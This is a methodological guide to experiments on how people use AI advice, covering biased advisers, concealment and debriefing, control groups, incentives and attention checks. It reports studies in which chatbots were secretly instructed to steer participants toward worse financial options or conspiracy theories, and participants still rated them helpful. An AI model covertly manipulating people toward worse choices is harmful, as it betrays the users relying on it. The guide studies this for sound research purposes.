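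Models can also refuse to argue for the option they are assigned. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AIs were instructed to argue for or against conspiracy theories. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to argue for them.

Researchers should record which option the adviser recommended in every conversation, because it may not always follow its instructions. Suppose it promoted the assigned option in 80% of conversations and had no influence in the rest. A measured effect of 40 points would then mean an average effect of 50 points in that 80%. Dropping the other conversations is risky, because an AI may stop favouring the assigned option when someone asks difficult questions. The remaining sample would then contain too few sceptical participants, and the analysis would overstate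 the effect.

Researchers should also check whether the adviser stayed truthful. Costello and colleagues found that instructing the AI to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. An adviser allowed to lie may therefore have a much larger effect than one that argues honestly for one side, so researchers should publish the exact instructions they gave it.

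Researchers also need to know whether the AI could have given good advice. When Greubel and colleagues asked the model to identify the better provider instead of telling it to promote one, it succeeded in 99% of 1,000 test runs. The bad advice therefore came from the instruction to promote one provider, not from an inability to compare the fees.

### The comparison group

With the coin flip, researchers can measure how far the adviser moves people, but they need an unaided arm to learn whether people would have done better alone. Comparing the leaning adviser with an AI that has no assigned lean shows only how much worse it is than the ordinary one. An AI with no assigned lean can still have a strong lean of its own, like the agent that kept choosing the same five options, so researchers should measure what it recommends before they call it neutral.

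Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues that compared a neutral adviser with two that secretly promoted a worse option, one of them using established techniques of influence. The 233 participants rated four options in everyday financial or emotional decisions before and after a conversation. The two biased advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times. Yet in the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called these advisers helpful, against 97.5% for the neutral one. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor way to detect harmful bias.

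### Concealing the lean and debriefing participants

All three experiments hid from participants that the adviser favoured one option. The main argument for hiding this is that people respond differently once they know, as they did when DiGiuseppe and Robison warned them. Customers of a real company may not know what its chatbot is instructed to sell, so an experiment that told participants would not reproduce that situation. The harm to participants can also be tiny, as with the few pence lost on a fund.

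But people can't fully consent to something researchers hide from them. Greubel and colleagues obtained consent to take part and approval from an ethics board, but participants did not know that the chatbot was promoting a provider. Leaving out a fact also differs from having an AI deny it when someone asks. Some tasks could cause harm outside the study. Sabour and colleagues used decisions that included choosing a weight-loss drug and coping with low self-esteem, and a participant in either situation might act on the bad advice. People on Prolific who discover that a study's chatbot misled them may also distrust later studies by other researchers.

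Debriefing, which means telling participants afterwards what the researchers concealed and why, can limit the harm. Researchers should first ask whether participants suspected anything, since the explanation would influence their answers. They should then state which option the adviser favoured and correct any false claims. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, later corrections reversed the rise in conspiracy beliefs. People whose AI had argued for a conspiracy theory also reported more trust in AI than those whose AI had argued against one, so a debriefing should address that trust. Online participants can leave before the last page, so researchers should also send the explanation through the platform. They should repay anyone who lost money by following the advice, which in the fund experiment would have cost less than 10p a person on average.

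Researchers can reduce deception by warning everyone, before they agree to take part, that the adviser may not act in their interest, and by promising an explanation at the end. The fund experiment suggests that this warning may not change the results, because people who knew that the bank had a stake in their choice followed its chatbot just as readily. Researchers can check by giving the warning to a random half of a pilot sample. They can then leave it out of the main study only if it changes the results and the advice can do little harm.

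## Running the study with a live chatbot

The fund chatbot and the coding agent replied to whatever participants typed, so no two people received exactly the same advice. In studies with a live chatbot, some participants ask nothing.

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked a representative sample of adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, then gave these requests to language models. GPT-5.2 recommended different stock allocations to men and women. *AI Financial Advice* attributes two thirds of that difference to men and women writing different requests, and the rest to gender labels. According to MIT Sloan, more structured requests produced better advice. An experiment that showed everyone the same recommendation would not capture these differences in advice.

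### People did worse than the models they used

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a persistent headache. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they considered relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for every scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions without knowing the intended answers.

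About three quarters of the participants, chosen at random, worked with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups provided 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
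| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as people with a model, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the people with a model named one, about 47% of the control group did.

The gap between 95% and 34.5% may overstate how much worse participants did than the models alone. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong conditions weren't penalized, so naming more conditions helped. Participants named only 1.33 on average. The level of care doesn't have this problem because everyone gave a single answer. There the gap was much smaller, at 56% for the models alone against about 43% for participants, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to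 chance.

### Where the conversations failed

Bean and colleagues saved every conversation, so they could look for where right answers were lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. So roughly 26 of the 95 points were lost before the model named a relevant condition, and at least another 34 were lost between the model's reply and the participant's final answer.

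Incomplete questions explain part of the earlier loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only some of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the models correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

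The later loss occurred because participants couldn't tell which suggestions to believe. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of which were correct. In participants' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, hardly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. A chatbot that asked more questions might reduce the earlier loss but would do little to reduce this one.

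### Fixing the model, its instructions and the length of the chat

Companies update their chatbots without changing the product's name, so researchers should use a dated version of the model through the company's API and record its settings. They should also run the model on every case many times before the study starts, since one answer doesn't show how often the model is right. Bean and colleagues collected 60 answers per model for each scenario.

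A chatbot's hidden instructions need as much care as the instructions to participants. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and others decided without discussing it. The chatbot's instructions described the decision, told it to stay on topic and gave an example in which Alice keeps £50 and donates £47. Human advisers got the same example, which made the comparison fairer. But the example may have led both kinds of adviser to favour an even split, hiding a difference between them.

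Researchers can set a minimum conversation length, a maximum or both. Bean and colleagues required at least one message per scenario and set no upper limit. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) let people talk to an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. A minimum ensures that everyone in the assisted arm gets some help, including people who would never have asked for it. A maximum keeps the cost predictable but can cut people off before they have read the advice. In the donation study, ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, against 64.5 for human advisers. Reading 525 words takes about two minutes, or half the average chatbot conversation. Participants who fall short of a minimum should stay in the analysis, because people who give up early probably differ from those who don't.

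Logs should contain every message, its time, the model version and any error. Maier and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, code the conversations for features such as whether the adviser gave reasons. A research assistant independently coded 10% of them. The researchers dropped five features for which agreement between the model and the assistant was below a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

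Researchers can also use the logs to see when the chatbot failed. In the medical study, GPT-4o and Llama 3 stopped replying to some participants, and Bean and colleagues replaced 98 people. These failures affect only the arms with a chatbot. If long messages are more likely to cause them, replacing the affected participants tends to remove the people who wrote the most. It is safer to let them finish the task and report the results with and without them.

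### What the control group does

A control group that does nothing is the simplest to run, and Gorodnichenko and Heil used one. The difference between the arms then includes any benefit of spending five minutes thinking about the decision, which people might have got from a blank page. The donation study has a related weakness, because people in the advice group stated a provisional amount before their final decision, while those without advice made only the final decision.

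A search engine is a tougher comparison than no help, and a more useful one if people already have it. If the control group in the medical study had received no help, the models might have looked beneficial. Zac and Gal's *The price of advice* also compared shopping with a chatbot to shopping with a traditional search. But what people normally use changes over time. Many search engines now show AI-written answers, and participants may have their own chatbots.

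Researchers can also give both arms the same information and add the chatbot in only one. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, did this with 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, that could appeal against their property tax. All had access to a website with personalised information, filing instructions and supporting evidence. A random half also had a chatbot on the site, so the difference between the halves measures what the chatbot added to the written material.

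Including a condition with human advisers shows whether an effect is specific to AI. This condition is harder to run because each decision needs two people online at the same time, and Maier and colleagues lost 11 people whom they could not match. They truthfully told everyone whether they would be talking to a person or a chatbot, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed it. The donation results were the same among those who believed it. The advisers were ordinary participants, so the study compares a chatbot with a stranger rather than a professional.

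### The effect of the offer and the effect of use

Suppose researchers offer a chatbot to 1,000 randomly chosen people and withhold it from another 1,000, and everyone makes one choice. Of those with the offer, 60% use it. The share of correct choices is 50% without the offer and 56% with it, so the offer raises correct choices by 6 points. If it affects only the people who use the chatbot, the other 40% contribute nothing to this gain, and

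effect per user = effect of the offer / share who use it = 6 / 0.60 = 10 points.

The figures behind this result could be:

| | Would use the chatbot (60%) | Would not use it (40%) | Whole arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not offered | 40% | 65% | 50% |
| Offered | 50% | 65% | 56% |

Researchers can't observe the 40% directly, because people in the arm without the offer don't reveal whether they would have used the chatbot. The chatbot helped the people who used it, but they were worse at the task to begin with. Researchers who see only that users scored 50% and non-users 65% might therefore conclude that the chatbot lowered scores by 15 points.

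The division is valid only if offering the chatbot doesn't affect people who don't use it. If an open chat window distracts non-users and lowers their performance by 2 points, then 0.6 × effect − 0.4 × 2 = 6, and the true effect per user is 11.3 points. If the offer spurs non-users to try harder and raises their performance by 2 points, the true effect is 8.7. Researchers should also count any contact with the chatbot as use. If they counted only people who sent at least three messages, and these made up 30% of the arm, the formula would give 20 points, because it would attribute to heavy users the gains of everyone who had sent one or two messages.

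Dividing doesn't make the evidence any stronger, because the margin of error grows in the same proportion, here from 4.4 points to 7.3. The 10-point estimate also applies only to people who chose to use the chatbot, so researchers can't infer from it what would happen if they made the others use it.

In the Dallas experiment, 78% of the households with the chatbot started a conversation. The share that filed an appeal without a human agent rose 9.1 points, from 41.4% to 50.5%. On the same assumption, the effect among households that used the chatbot was 9.1 / 0.78 = 11.7 points. A county deciding whether to add a chatbot to its website needs the 9.1-point figure, because it can't make people use the chatbot. In the medical study, everyone assigned a model had to send it a message, so the result is close to the effect of compulsory use. People who were free to ignore the model might have done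 better by searching the web.

### Changed behaviour and better decisions

Holz and colleagues report that the chatbot led more households to file appeals, but filing is not necessarily a good decision. Judging the quality of those decisions would also require knowing how much tax the households saved and how much time they spent. The same problem applies to the donation and spending experiments.

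In the donation study, people with ChatGPT gave an average of £25.80, people with a human adviser £28.30 and people without advice £30.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. Based on the published test, the effect of ChatGPT compared with no advice could plausibly be anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1, so the study doesn't rule out a sizeable drop in giving. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, which again shows that ratings are a poor measure of influence. ChatGPT also affirmed what the participant was planning in 87% of conversations, against 47% for human advisers, and advice that mostly agrees with people can do little to change their minds. Even a large change in donations would not have shown whether decisions got better or worse, because there is no correct amount to give.

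Gorodnichenko and Heil did find a change when they surveyed about 4,000 Americans on Prolific in July 2026 and randomly gave them information about past inflation, a conversation with an AI, both or neither. These four groups let researchers test whether the conversation alters how people act on their expectations. In a hypothetical example, news of higher inflation raises planned monthly spending by $30 among people who had no conversation and lowers it by $10 among people who had one. The conversation has then changed the response to the news by −$40.

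In the experiment, people mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally advised them to cut back. Gorodnichenko and Heil found that this changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Their uncertainty about inflation and their understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same, so they seem to have learned what to do more than why. Cutting back is sensible for a household with expensive debts but may be a mistake for one that needs a new boiler before prices rise, so the change in spending can't show whether people made better decisions.

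The medical study measures quality by comparing each answer with the doctors' judgement. Its main figure counts all mistakes equally, so Bean and colleagues also checked the direction of the errors and found that people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Some studies record both behaviour and a sign of quality, and behaviour can change without quality improving. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had people in the UK discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Three quarters of the participants later said they had followed its advice, but their well-being did not improve. In Zac and Gal's experiment, 265 people had €15 to spend on clothing from Amazon. ProMarket reports that those who relied on a chatbot tended to spend more without getting better products.

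Researchers can calculate the quality of investment decisions from the assets people hold. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) used return loss, the expected return that investors give up by diversifying too little for the risk they take. Return loss fell by an average of 0.43 percentage points after investors adopted an AI assistant. Investors chose whether to adopt it, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide, but the measure would suit such an experiment.

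### How soon the results age

Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time all three models were out of date. The researchers call their results a lower bound, since newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

The stages of the conversation give some idea of what a better model could change. When given the whole scenario, the old models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge would hardly help. They mentioned one in about 69% of conversations with participants, but at most 34.5% of participants' answers contained one, about half as many. If a new model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation and participants still repeated it half the time, about 50% of answers would contain one, close to the rough figure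 of 47% for people without a model. A large gain would require a chatbot that also makes clear which of its suggestions to take seriously, and newer models may do this better.

Results with people may also become outdated more slowly than the models' own scores. In the ChatBench experiment, the stronger model's lead shrank by more than half when people used the models. Researchers can estimate how quickly their own result will become outdated by including a weaker and a stronger model in the same study. In the medical study, the models' ranking also changed. Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions when tested alone, but it mentioned a relevant one most often in conversation (73%, against 67% for Llama 3). The difference between those two rates could be due to chance.

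Researchers can easily update part of a study by saving participants' messages and sending them to each new model, as they can with the requests that Choukhmane and colleagues' participants wrote. This works for an opening question but not for a whole conversation, because people would have reacted differently to different replies. Updating the rest of the study requires new participants, so researchers should publish the instructions, cases and software needed to repeat it.

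### Whether simulated users can replace participants

If a language model could play the participant, researchers could repeat a study within hours of a new release. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) proposed using models this way, as a "Homo silicus" that researchers can give money, place in a scenario and observe.

Bean and colleagues tested the idea by having GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. The simulated patients did much better than real people, choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the level of care.

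The simulation also predicted poorly which scenarios people find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients did 10 points better on the level of care, real people did only 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, the simulated and real results were unrelated.

In the donation study, asking a model one question also failed to predict what people would do or what the model would advise them. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the decision as if it were a participant, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, while real people without advice gave about £30. It also gave everything when they prompted it as an adviser, but in real conversations the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70.

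GPT-4o is an old model, and Bean and colleagues gave it only a short description of its role, so better simulations are possible. Anyone who proposes a better simulation should first show that it reproduces the results of a study with real people, including how much those people differ from one another. Until then, simulated users are best for rehearsals. Before paying any participants, researchers can run a few hundred simulated conversations to check whether the chatbot times out, leaves its topic or breaks its instructions.

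## Paying participants and telling them how they are scored

People on Prolific take part largely for the money, so how researchers pay them can change how they decide. Under flat pay, a participant in the flight study gets £4.50 however well or badly they judge the flights. Suppose the instructions take six minutes. Someone who then thinks about each of the 24 flights for a minute finishes in half an hour and earns £9 an hour. Someone who accepts every AI answer after ten seconds finishes in ten minutes and earns £27 an hour. They also get more flights right than the average person in the assisted arm. Accepting every answer is therefore the best strategy for the participant, even though researchers might call it overreliance.

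### When saving effort is worth a mistake

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turn this into a formula. Suppose a right answer earns g, a wrong one loses l, and working out the answer costs effort worth e. If the AI is right with probability P(AI), accepting its answer earns (g + l) × P(AI) − l on average. Working it out alone earns (g + l) × P(person) − l − e. Accepting is therefore at least as good whenever

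P(AI) ≥ P(person) − e / (g + l).

If a participant values their time at £9 an hour, or 0.25p a second, and needs ten seconds to work out an answer, the effort costs them 2.5p. If a right answer earns 12p and a wrong one loses 12p, the difference between them is 24p, so avoiding the effort is worth 2.5/24, or about 10 percentage points of accuracy. A participant who would be right 75% of the time alone is therefore better off accepting the answers of an AI that is right only 65% of the time. Under flat pay, right answers earn nothing extra and wrong ones lose nothing, so accepting is best however poor the AI is.

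The formula predicts that people will follow wrong advice less often when right answers pay more. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this with 114 people who solved large mazes with an AI's suggestions. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher.

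*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that a bonus for accuracy did not significantly raise accuracy or make people less likely to follow wrong verdicts from an AI. Participants checked facts in sentences written by an AI, and some could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right. This all-or-nothing rule may partly explain the result. Someone who is right on 69% of sentences has a 40% chance of earning the bonus after six sentences but only a 21% chance after 20, so the bonus depends heavily on luck and such a person has better odds if they rate fewer sentences.

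The measured benefit of the AI was also smaller with the bonus. Search results and quotations found by the AI raised accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3% without a bonus, and from 68.9% to 72.4% with one. Only the first gain was statistically significant, but the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance.

Paying people to think for themselves can backfire. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs, with one of three payment rules:

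| Payment for a right answer | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it alone | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it alone when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Much of the apparent independence under the second rule was fake. Participants chose to solve a photograph and then entered the AI's answer 45% of the time, against 17% under the first rule, and some admitted that they did it for the bonus. Holstein and colleagues report the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally well within chance for groups of 60. The changes in behaviour are far too large to be due to chance. A study that pays participants to disagree with the AI or ignore it therefore cannot measure how much they rely on it.

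### How researchers choose what to pay

Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers in which crowd workers made decisions with AI. Of these, 83 mentioned a base payment, 52 mentioned a bonus, and 47 mentioned both. Eight had no information about pay.

Most researchers gave no reason for the amounts they chose. A few followed the minimum wage or the platform's advice, or based pay on how long the task took in a pilot. Bonus rules varied widely. One study paid $5 to anyone with more than 65% accuracy, another paid 5 cents per right answer, and a third added 5 cents for a right answer and took away 2 cents for a wrong one. Only 12 papers considered how pay might have affected the results, and only 5 discussed how the researchers explained the payment to participants, although other researchers may have explained it without reporting it.

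Kaur and colleagues propose five steps:

1. Decide what the payment should achieve, such as careful work or realistic stakes.
2. Set a fair base payment, using a pilot to check how long the task takes and how hard it is.
3. Design the bonus, including its size, the behaviour it rewards and how performance converts into money.
4. Ask participants whether the pay was fair and whether it motivated them.
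5. Consider how the payment may have affected the results.

Kaur and colleagues try the steps on a trip-planning study that had paid £8 an hour plus 20p per right answer. They considered paying more for right answers when the AI was wrong, to discourage blind acceptance, but rejected this because the study was meant to measure how people rely on an AI when nobody rewards them for relying on it well. They also provide a template for reporting the purpose of the payment, the base rate and the reason for it, the maximum bonus, the payment rule, and the average and median amounts participants received. No one has yet tested whether studies that follow these steps produce better data.

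### What a bonus of 12p is worth

In the card game, participants won or lost a point in each of 24 rounds and received 12p per point. Someone who is right with probability p can expect 24 × (2p − 1) points:

- at 70% accuracy: 9.6 points, or £1.15
- at 75% accuracy: 12 points, or £1.44

Raising accuracy from 70% to 75% earns a participant about 29p more, or 1.2p a round. At £9 an hour, that pays for about five seconds of thought. If reaching 75% takes more than five extra seconds a round, a participant who cares only about money should stay at 70%. Luck also changes the bonus by more than the extra effort does. At 70% accuracy, the standard deviation of the bonus is about 54p, so the final payment is weak evidence of whether the extra effort was worthwhile.

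Deducting money for mistakes makes a bonus cheaper and gives participants a stronger incentive to answer accurately. If the game had paid 12p per right answer and deducted nothing, a participant with 70% accuracy would have earned £2.02, and reaching 75% would have added only 14p, so the researchers would have paid more for half the incentive. But Kaur and colleagues warn that large penalties may discourage people from taking part. Researchers also need to decide what happens if someone's total falls below zero.

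### Paying for what the analysis measures

Participants who respond to a bonus will try to do well by the payment rule, so researchers should judge their decisions by the same rule. Only 7 of the 39 studies that Hullman and colleagues checked did so. In the earlier example of 100 patients, 20 of them infected, a researcher who paid 5p per right answer would give £4.00 to someone who treated nobody and £3.50 to someone who treated all the infected patients and 30 healthy ones. If the researcher then counted a missed infection as ten times worse than an unnecessary treatment, participants would lose marks for decisions that the bonus had rewarded.

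The card game has a subtler mismatch. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez paid participants for guessing the colour of the drawn card but judged guesses by the more common colour in the pile. Both rules favour the same guess, but guessing black instead of red costs a participant 19p on average when 90% of the pile is red and only 2p when 54% is red. Participants therefore had little reason to think hard about nearly even piles, although the analysis counts both mistakes equally. A study that asks for probabilities should pay by a proper scoring rule and use the same rule in the analysis.

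### Paying people to admit that they don't know

The film-question experiments also show how access to an AI changes decisions when participants can always reply "I don't know", and how far money alters that effect. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five of them with 3,132 people, using the same six questions in each. They chose questions about visual details that online text rarely mentions, so that the AI would answer incorrectly.

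The first two experiments had no money at stake. In the first, the share of "I don't know" replies fell from 36% to 6% when participants could ask a live AI. The AI sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers, and the share fell from 44% to 3%.

In the other three experiments, a random half of participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Under this rule, people should answer only if they think they are more than 50% likely to be right.

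| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule stated once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder on every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Reminder, and advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
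| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in the first of these three experiments. On a 100-point scale, access to the AI raised it from 30 to 76 without money and from 38 to 74 with money.

Money made people more sceptical of the AI. In the two experiments where they could choose whether to ask for advice, money reduced the average number of questions on which they asked from 5.44 to 4.93 in one and from 5.27 to 4.53 in the other. In the experiment with reminders and optional advice, it reduced the accuracy lost through access to the AI from 17 points to 11. But money increased "I don't know" replies by similar amounts with and without the AI, so the gap between the two groups remained at 30 points or more. None of the three experiments supported the researchers' prediction that money would have less effect on these replies when the AI was available.

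Researchers can also use the payment rule to calculate what access to the AI cost participants. In the same experiment, paid participants without the AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, and were undecided on 41%, for an average loss of 3 cents over six questions. Those with the AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and were undecided on 8%, for an average loss of 36 cents. Access therefore cost them about 33 cents each, and answering "I don't know" to every question would have been better than either group's average result.

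Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" replies can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegating was sensible depends on what participants knew, and they had little way of telling that the AI was so bad at these questions. Someone who believed it was right 70% of the time would have followed the payment rule by giving its answer. How people would behave if they knew the AI's accuracy, and whether the effect is as large with an AI that is usually right, remain untested.

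### Making the rule clear

When participants read the payment rule only once, it had no reliable effect on how often they replied "I don't know". When every question included a reminder, the rule raised these replies by 9 points without the AI and 6 points with it. The experiment with reminders also dropped the confidence question. That question may have encouraged guessing, so removing it may explain part of the change. Reminders are still worth including because they cost nothing.

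The scoring rule should be short and use amounts of money rather than formulas. In the flight study, it could read: "You start with a bonus of £1.20. Each right answer adds 5p and each wrong answer takes away 5p." With 24 flights, nobody can end below zero. Researchers can then ask participants what the bonus would be after 14 right answers and 10 wrong ones (£1.40). At the accuracies in the example, bonuses would add about £610 to the study's cost. If participants state probabilities, the instructions should explain that giving their honest estimate earns the most on average.

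Holstein and colleagues tested whether participants understood their payment rule and excluded anyone who failed twice. Because the rules differed between groups, a complicated rule could have excluded more people than a simple one. The flight study avoids this by using the same rule and test in both arms.

Researchers should also pay what they promise. Kaur and colleagues describe a study in which researchers told participants that at least the top half would earn a $2 bonus, then paid it to everyone. Nobody lost money, but people who discover this may stop believing payment rules in later studies.

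### Feedback after each decision

With feedback, participants can learn when the AI tends to fail. In the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, participants who received feedback also earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people who received neither the rewards nor feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad. Still, among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was 84.8% when the chatbot was right and 40.6% when it was wrong.

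That experiment always combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Separating their effects would take four groups: pay only, feedback only, both, and neither.

Feedback can also mislead when outcomes depend partly on luck. In the card game, someone who correctly guesses red for a pile that is 60% red still sees a black card 40% of the time, and may wrongly blame the guess or the AI.

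Vasconcelos and colleagues gave feedback during training but not in the main part of the experiment, because they did not want participants' opinion of the AI to change while they were measuring reliance. This suits a study of how people use an AI they already know. If real users would find out after every decision whether they had been right, researchers should tell participants too. Either way, both arms need the same feedback, because feedback also teaches people the task.

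### Fair pay and real stakes

The base payment should be fair on its own, because a bonus depends on luck and on which group a participant is in. Holstein and colleagues paid £1 for a study that took a median of 12 minutes, or £5 an hour. The average bonus of 81p raised this to just over £9 an hour, so someone who took the median time but earned a smaller bonus could fall below Prolific's recommended minimum. Participants given a bad AI may also earn less, and researchers can make up the difference afterwards.

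Fair pay and a small bonus give people a reason to take the task seriously, but they don't reproduce the stakes of a real decision. A doctor who follows bad advice risks a patient's health and possibly a career. By Holstein and colleagues' formula, higher stakes should make people check the AI more, so a low-paid experiment may overstate how often professionals would accept wrong advice. However, a heavy caseload discourages checking, because each minute spent on it leaves less time for other cases.

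Paying participants for their answer on just one flight, chosen at random at the end, can make each decision feel more important without spending more. A £1.20 prize for getting that flight right costs the same on average as paying 5p for each right answer on all 24. Kaur and colleagues caution that random bonuses may discourage people who perform well, since they can still end up with nothing.

Researchers can also test whether stakes matter by randomly assigning participants in both arms to earn 2p or 20p per right answer. If the AI's effect is clearly different at 20p, that is a reason to doubt that it will be the same when a mistake costs thousands of pounds. If the effect is the same at both levels, that is only weak evidence that it would hold at higher stakes, because 20p is still very little.

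## Screening out inattention and outside AI use

Even with good pay, some participants click through without reading, and others get their answers from their own chatbots. Both behaviors distort the comparison between the arms, and the rules researchers use to remove these participants can distort it too.

### What each kind of check can detect

An attention check tests whether participants are reading, for example by telling them to choose "disagree" on a particular line. A comprehension check, such as the bonus question suggested earlier for the flight study, tests whether they understand the task. A timing check flags anyone who answers faster than a person could read.

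| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | People who aren't reading at that moment | People who misunderstand the task or stop reading later |
| Comprehension | People who misread the instructions or the scoring rule | People who understand the task but make no effort |
| Timing | People who click without reading | People who answer slowly with outside help |

These checks are older than chatbots and catch AI use only indirectly. Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* compared 46 suspected AI users with 153 other people who took the same survey about drones and privacy. The suspected users were no faster, with a median time of about ten minutes against about six for the others, though that gap could be due to chance. So a minimum time would have missed most of them. The comprehension check worked better, as only 67% of the suspected users passed it, compared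 with 91% of the others. Leading chatbots answer that question correctly, so the suspected users who failed it probably used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

Attention checks with written answers can also help. When Xu and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball, 41% of participants suspected of using AI replied with more than one word, compared with 6% of the others. Such signs may not last, because each new model writes a little differently.

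Comprehension checks should come before random assignment. Prolific requires researchers to let participants who fail a check try again. Anyone who fails the second time leaves the study before being assigned to an arm, so these removals can't make the arms differ.

### Excluding people after assignment

In the card game about confidence alignment, participants took the checks after joining a group. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used three easy rounds, with piles that were 0%, 75% and 100% red. For each round, they calculated the average confidence across all groups. They then excluded anyone who was more than one standard deviation from that average in more than one of the three rounds. This removed:

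- 15 of 100 people whose cards were biased away from the AI
- 20 of 99 with unbiased cards
- 17 of 102 whose cards were biased towards the AI
- 9 of 100 with the same bias and the recalibrated AI.

The check rounds were the same in every group, and chance alone would produce differences this large in the number of people lost about one time in six. The differences still matter for the study's cleanest comparison, between the original AI and the recalibrated one, where the groups lost 17 and 9 people respectively. Suppose the recalibrated group kept eight weak players of a kind that the other group lost, and each matched the best guess 20 percentage points less often than the rest. The average of the 91 people left in the recalibrated group would fall by 8/91 × 20, or 1.8 points, about as large as the whole measured effect of recalibration.

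The rule also excludes attentive people whose answers are unusual. If confidence followed a bell curve, 32% of people would be more than one standard deviation from the average in each round. If their deviations in the three rounds were unrelated, the rule would exclude 24% of people even if everyone paid full attention. A fixed limit is easier to defend, such as excluding anyone who states more than 20% confidence in red when all 21 visible cards are black.

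Removing equal numbers from each arm doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Suppose the researchers in the flight study exclude anyone who averages less than five seconds per flight, and this removes 20 people from each arm. In the unaided arm these people were guessing and scored 50%. In the assisted arm they were copying the AI and scored 75%. The results become:

- unaided arm: (200 × 60% − 20 × 50%) / 180 = 61.1%
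- assisted arm: (200 × 67% − 20 × 75%) / 180 = 66.1%

The measured effect drops from 7 points to 5. If having the AI leads 60 people to hurry instead of 20, the measured effect drops to about 2.5. Participants in the assisted arm are fast partly because the AI helps them, so excluding fast participants removes some of the effect the study is meant to measure.

Screening people before the main study is safer. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting widely for a short baseline study, then inviting only those who gave good data to the main one. The main result then applies to careful participants, who may use AI advice differently from everyone else.

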